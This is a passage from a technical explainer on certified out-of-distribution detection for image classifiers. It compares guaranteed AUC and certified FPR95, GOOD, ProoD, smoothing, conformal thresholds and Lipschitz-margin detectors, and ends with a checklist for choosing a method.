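The guaranteed AUC depends on comparisons with all ID images, whereas FPR95 depends on the least confident 5% of them. Suppose that 60 of 100 ID images score 0.99, 30 score 0.85 and 10 score 0.50, and that the proven upper bounds on the OOD images' scores all lie between 0.86 and 0.95. The ID score is above the OOD bound in 60% of pairs, so the guaranteed AUC is 60%. But a threshold that accepts 95 of the 100 ID images can't be higher than 0.50, and every OOD bound is above that, so the certified FPR95 is 100%. A threshold of 0.96 would provably reject every OOD image, but also 40% of the ID images.

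The two measures do constrain each other. Let $A$ be the guaranteed AUC and $F$ the certified FPR95, both as fractions. The accepted 95% of ID images outscore every OOD image whose bound is below the threshold, and the rejected 5% lose to every OOD image whose bound reaches it. Therefore

$$0.95\,(1-F) \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1 - 0.05\,F .$$

A detector can thus have a guaranteed AUC as high as 95% and still have a certified FPR95 of 100%. Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD-100, which uses interval bounds to train the whole classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, their version has a guaranteed AUC of 74.6% against photographs of classrooms, but its certified FPR95 is 100%. This FPR95 bound is nearly tight, because their attacks got 99% of the photographs accepted as ID.

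### Certified rejection in practice

An appendix by Meinke and colleagues reports these rates for a radius of 0.01. Lower is better in every column.

| ID and OOD data | Detector | FPR95 | Adversarial FPR95 | Certified FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 48.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| | Discriminator alone | 83.9% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| | GOOD-80 | 65.1% | 84.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, classrooms | ProoD | 0.0% | 98.7% | 100% |
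| | Discriminator alone | 76.7% | 84.7% | 85.3% |
| | GOOD-80 | 6.0% | 24.7% | 100% |
| Restricted ImageNet, flowers | ProoD | 18.5% | 100% | 100% |
| | Discriminator alone | 59.2% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet, cars | ProoD | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| | Discriminator alone | 51.7% | 62.3% | 63.7% |

ProoD detects cars and classrooms very well when the images are unaltered, but it accepts nearly all of them under attack. The 99.9% for CIFAR-100 means that one photograph in 1,000 had a bound below the threshold.

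As with the guaranteed AUC, the cause is the classifier's uncertainty about some ID images. If the classifier gives a dog photograph a confidence of 0.60 and the discriminator outputs 0.95, the combined score is 0.575. A threshold that accepts this photograph can provably reject an OOD image only if the discriminator's limit for that image is below 0.528.

GOOD-80 is harder to judge. Attacks got only 24.7% of the classroom photographs accepted, yet the certificates exclude none of the remaining 75.3%.

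Meinke and colleagues go too far in concluding that non-trivial bounds on the adversarial FPR are beyond all current methods, including ProoD. Their own discriminator provably rejects 36.3% of the cars, although it also accepts half of them without any attack. The inequality above gives a much better result when the ID data are SVHN house numbers. The original GOOD-100 then has a guaranteed AUC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 photographs at a radius of 0.03, so its certified FPR95 is at most about 38%. The same calculation gives 22% for classrooms. Their conclusion fits the photographic tasks they tested, where ID and OOD images are harder to tell apart.

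Adding a classifier to a discriminator can only worsen its certified FPR95 and lower its guaranteed AUC. DISTRO reuses ProoD's discriminator, so it is limited by that discriminator's guarantees, and ROSS has no proven bound. Neither shows that the problem is solved, though a different method may have done better since.

A system can keep more of the guarantee by applying two tests with separate thresholds and rejecting an input if either the discriminator's output or the combined confidence is too low. If each threshold accepts 95% of ID images, the system accepts at least 90% of them. On Restricted ImageNet, it would still reject practically all unaltered cars and provably reject at least 36.3% of attacked ones. Meinke and colleagues did not test this rule, and it could reject up to another 5% of ID images, which is a large loss for a guarantee that covers about a third of the attacks.

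### Statistical limits on false alarms

A different kind of guarantee limits how often the detector rejects ordinary ID inputs. It requires no bound on the network. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023) developed it for outlier detection in *Testing for outliers with conformal p-values*. With $n$ held-out ID inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \le S(x)\}}{n+1},$$

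and the detector rejects $x$ if $p(x) \le \alpha$. With 999 held-out inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, it rejects $x$ if at most 49 of them score as low as $x$ or lower. A limit of 5% needs at least 19 held-out inputs, since $p$ can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$.

The guarantee is that the detector rejects a new ID input with probability at most $\alpha$. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new input and the held-out inputs is equally likely. The new input is then no more likely to rank among the lowest 5% than any held-out input. The probability is an average over possible held-out samples, so the rejection rate for a particular sample can be somewhat higher than $\alpha$.

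An attacker who lowers the score of a dog photograph breaks this assumption, because the altered photograph is no longer a typical draw from the ID data, and the false-alarm limit then fails. The assumption and the limit both still hold if the attacker instead raises the score of a chimpanzee photograph, but the limit does not prevent this attack because it never covered OOD inputs.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) bound missed outliers instead, in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": the bound holds with high probability, up to a small error. Their method needs a clean ID sample and an unlabelled sample in which at most a known share $\pi$ of the inputs are outliers. The share of outliers that score below the threshold follows by subtraction:

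$$F_{\text{OOD}}(\tau) = \frac{F_{\text{mixed}}(\tau) - (1-\pi)\,F_{\text{ID}}(\tau)}{\pi},$$

where each $F$ is the share of that group below $\tau$. If the threshold rejects 5% of ID inputs and 12.5% of a mixed sample with 10% outliers, it must reject 80% of the outliers. Rare outliers need large samples, because an error of one percentage point in the mixed sample becomes an error of ten points in the result.

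This guarantee applies to the chimpanzee only if future outliers resemble those in the mixed sample. An attacker who starts altering photographs after the operator sets the threshold violates that assumption.

### A guarantee that holds while detection fails

Some detectors continue to learn in use by storing incoming inputs in a memory bank and comparing new inputs with it. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) analyses how such a detector can poison itself without any attacker. One common design stores the inputs in each batch that look most OOD as outliers. If a batch contains only dogs, the detector stores the oddest dogs as outliers. Similar dogs then look more like outliers and enter the bank too.

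Let $\rho$ be the share of the bank that is really ID. In Balachandran's measurements, the expected share of ID inputs among the next additions is close to $a + b\rho$. If $b < 1$, the bank settles at $\rho = a/(1-b)$, or at 1 if $a/(1-b)$ exceeds 1. When 1% of inputs were outliers, the fitted values were $a = 0.94$ and $b = 0.03$, which puts the bank at 97% ID. When half were outliers, the fitted values were $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.90$, which puts it at 20%. The problem is worst where outliers are rare. In streams with at most 10% outliers, arriving in bursts, updating the bank lowered the AUC by 16.3 percentage points on average, and by 11.4 points in a repeat with new random seeds.

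The proposed remedy, WARDEN, decides what to store by comparing inputs with a fixed reserve of ID examples and never with the bank itself. It rejects inputs using conformal p-values. Balachandran then attacked it by moving the features of each outlier part of the way towards the nearest ID example in the reserve. In this work, a higher score means more OOD and a "false positive" is a rejected ID input, the reverse of the convention behind FPR95. In plain terms, the results are:

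| Share of the distance moved | ID inputs rejected | OOD inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 0.75 | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The average false alarm rate stayed well below the 10% limit at every attack strength, but the detector stopped detecting outliers. False alarms fell slightly because half of the 10% is reserved for a second test based on the bank, which receives no new outliers under attack.

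The attack changes features directly, so its strength isn't a radius in pixels. The experiment therefore doesn't show how small a change to an image would have the same effect. The work is also a preprint by a single independent researcher. But the pattern follows from the guarantee's assumptions, since the attacker never changed an ID input.

Leaving the detector unchanged is also risky, because it may reject too many ID inputs. In these tests, thresholds set on training data rejected 19.4% of new ID inputs instead of the intended 10%, while thresholds set on held-out ID data from the test source rejected 10.0%. An operator who has only unlabelled inputs can still limit false alarms by assuming a maximum share of outliers. For example, if outliers make up at most 5% of the stream and the threshold rejects 9.5% of all inputs, it rejects at most 10% of the ID inputs, even if every rejected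 input is ID. The threshold must be slightly lower to allow for sampling error.

This safety lowers the detection rate, and some of the loss is unavoidable. A rise in low scores can mean that ID inputs have drifted or that the stream now contains outliers resembling unusual ID inputs, and unlabelled data can look identical in the two cases. Balachandran proves that a threshold that keeps false alarms below 10% under drift may catch at most 69% of the outliers if they make up 5% of the stream, and at most 53% if they make up 10%.

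### Attacks on ID inputs

ProoD's certificates don't cover attacks on in-distribution images, so Meinke and colleagues also combined its CIFAR-10 discriminator, with a shift of 3, with an adversarially trained classifier. The combined model keeps that classifier's resistance to label changes and its accuracy of 87.4%.

| OOD data | Detector | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
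| CIFAR-100 | Robust classifier | 82.7% | 75.3% | 0% |
| | With discriminator | 82.9% | 75.6% | 14.3% |
| SVHN | Robust classifier | 90.0% | 84.0% | 0% |
| | With discriminator | 90.4% | 84.5% | 17.9% |

The discriminator adds little here, though it does no harm. The guarantee is far below ordinary ProoD's 46.1% against CIFAR-100, probably because robust classifiers tend to be less confident on ID images. The classifier provides nearly all the protection seen in the adversarial AUC, but ProoD's bound doesn't use it.

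Another approach lets an attacker change the label but guarantees that the system then refuses to answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the margin $m(x)$, the gap between the largest class output and the next largest. Suppose that changing an input $x$ to $x'$, by an $l_2$ distance of at most $\varepsilon$, changes its label from "dog" to "frog". "Dog" led "frog" by at least $m(x)$ before the change, and "frog" leads "dog" by at least $m(x')$ after it, so the difference between the two outputs has moved by at least $m(x) + m(x')$.

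If the network has Lipschitz constant $L$, its list of outputs can move by at most $L\varepsilon$, and the difference between any two of them by at most $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$. Since $m(x)$ can't be negative,

$$m(x') \;\le\; \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon - m(x) \;\le\; \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon .$$

A system that refuses every input with a margin of at most $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$ will refuse every attack that changes the label within radius $\varepsilon$, but it will also refuse many clean images. On SortNet, a CIFAR-10 network built to have a known Lipschitz constant, the rule refused 10.5% of clean images at a radius of 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. Covering ProoD's $l_\infty$ ball requires an $l_2$ radius of 0.55, which would mean refusing more than half of all clean images.

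Zhang and colleagues report that a test based on SortNet's certified radius rejects 22.0% of images at a radius of 0.1, twice as many as the margin test. With the same constants, the two tests should reject the same images, because "certified radius below $\varepsilon$" and "margin below $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$" are the same condition. The difference presumably comes from how the tests calculated the certified radius.

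For standard networks the true constant is unknown, and the detectors estimate a local value from a perturbed copy of the input. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they rejected every attacked image in the test at a radius of 0.1, along with about 30% of clean images. The proof covers only about 75% of the attacked images, those for which the estimate was high enough. An operator can't tell whether the proof covers a given input, because checking the estimate requires the unaltered original, which the operator doesn't have. The method takes 0.07 to 0.15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, compared with 0.44 seconds for smoothing with 512 noisy copies.

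The rule doesn't protect against score-raising attacks on OOD images. If the network weakly labels a chimpanzee image "dog", an attacker can make it confident in that label without changing the label. The same Lipschitz constant also bounds this attack, since no margin can rise by more than $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, but guarding against it would require a higher threshold, which would reject still more ID images. An attacker can also cause an ordinary dog image to be rejected by reducing its margin.

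Smoothing can protect against attacks in both directions with one threshold, because its bounds limit how far an attack can lower or raise a score. Suppose 95% of ID images have a smoothed confidence of at least 0.60. Within a radius of $\sigma/2$, an attacker can't lower any of these below 0.40, so a threshold of 0.40 accepts them even under attack. The detector then provably rejects an attacked OOD image if its original smoothed confidence was below 0.23. With a threshold of 0.60, which doesn't protect ID images, that cutoff would be 0.40. These values assume exact averages, and estimates from noisy copies need an additional allowance for sampling error.

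### Choosing a method

The four families of certificates differ in the attacks they cover and in their drawbacks. CCU adds two probability densities to a classifier. The accuracy figures are for CIFAR-10.

| | Interval-bound training (GOOD) | Added discriminator (ProoD) | Smoothing | Density models (CCU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack covered | Raising OOD scores | Raising OOD scores | Raising or lowering scores | Raising scores of noise far from the ID data |
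| Norm | $l_\infty$ | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$ | A distance shaped by the ID data |
| Low confidence at infinity | No guarantee | Yes, except along rays where the features stop changing | No guarantee | Yes |
| Accuracy cost | 5 to 8 points | None measurable | Grows with the noise | 0.2 points |
| Compute | 900 passes through the training data; fast in use | About 16 extra hours of training; fast in use | Hundreds to thousands of network passes per input | Two mixtures of 100 Gaussians alongside the classifier |
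| Outlier data | Required | Required | Not required for the bound | Required |

The choice can proceed in this order:

1. Decide which error an attacker would want and what changes are possible. If wrongly rejecting an ID input is dangerous, GOOD, ProoD and CCU are not enough on their own.
2. Check whether any input can grow without limit. If so, add a range check where extreme values are invalid, and consider ProoD or CCU where they are legitimate.
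3. For small changes to every pixel, start with interval bounds. GOOD is worth trying if there are few classes and the ID images look very different from likely outliers, as house numbers do from photographs. For a deep classifier or many classes, add a discriminator, which can also go onto a classifier already in service.
4. For changes limited in $l_2$ length, or for protection in both directions, consider smoothing. First check that the classifier still works on noisy images and that the system has time for the extra passes.
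5. Set the threshold with conformal p-values on recent ID data that played no part in training or in choosing the method. Repeat this when the source of the inputs changes, and don't let the detector choose its own reference data.
6. Measure the ordinary, adversarial and certified FPR at that exact threshold, on near as well as far OOD images. If the certified rate is close to 100%, try a stricter threshold or a separate test on the discriminator, and count the additional ID images that each would reject.
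7. If the certified rate is still too high, treat an accepted input as unverified. A wrong acceptance should then not be able to trigger a dangerous action without a second check, such as another sensor or a person.
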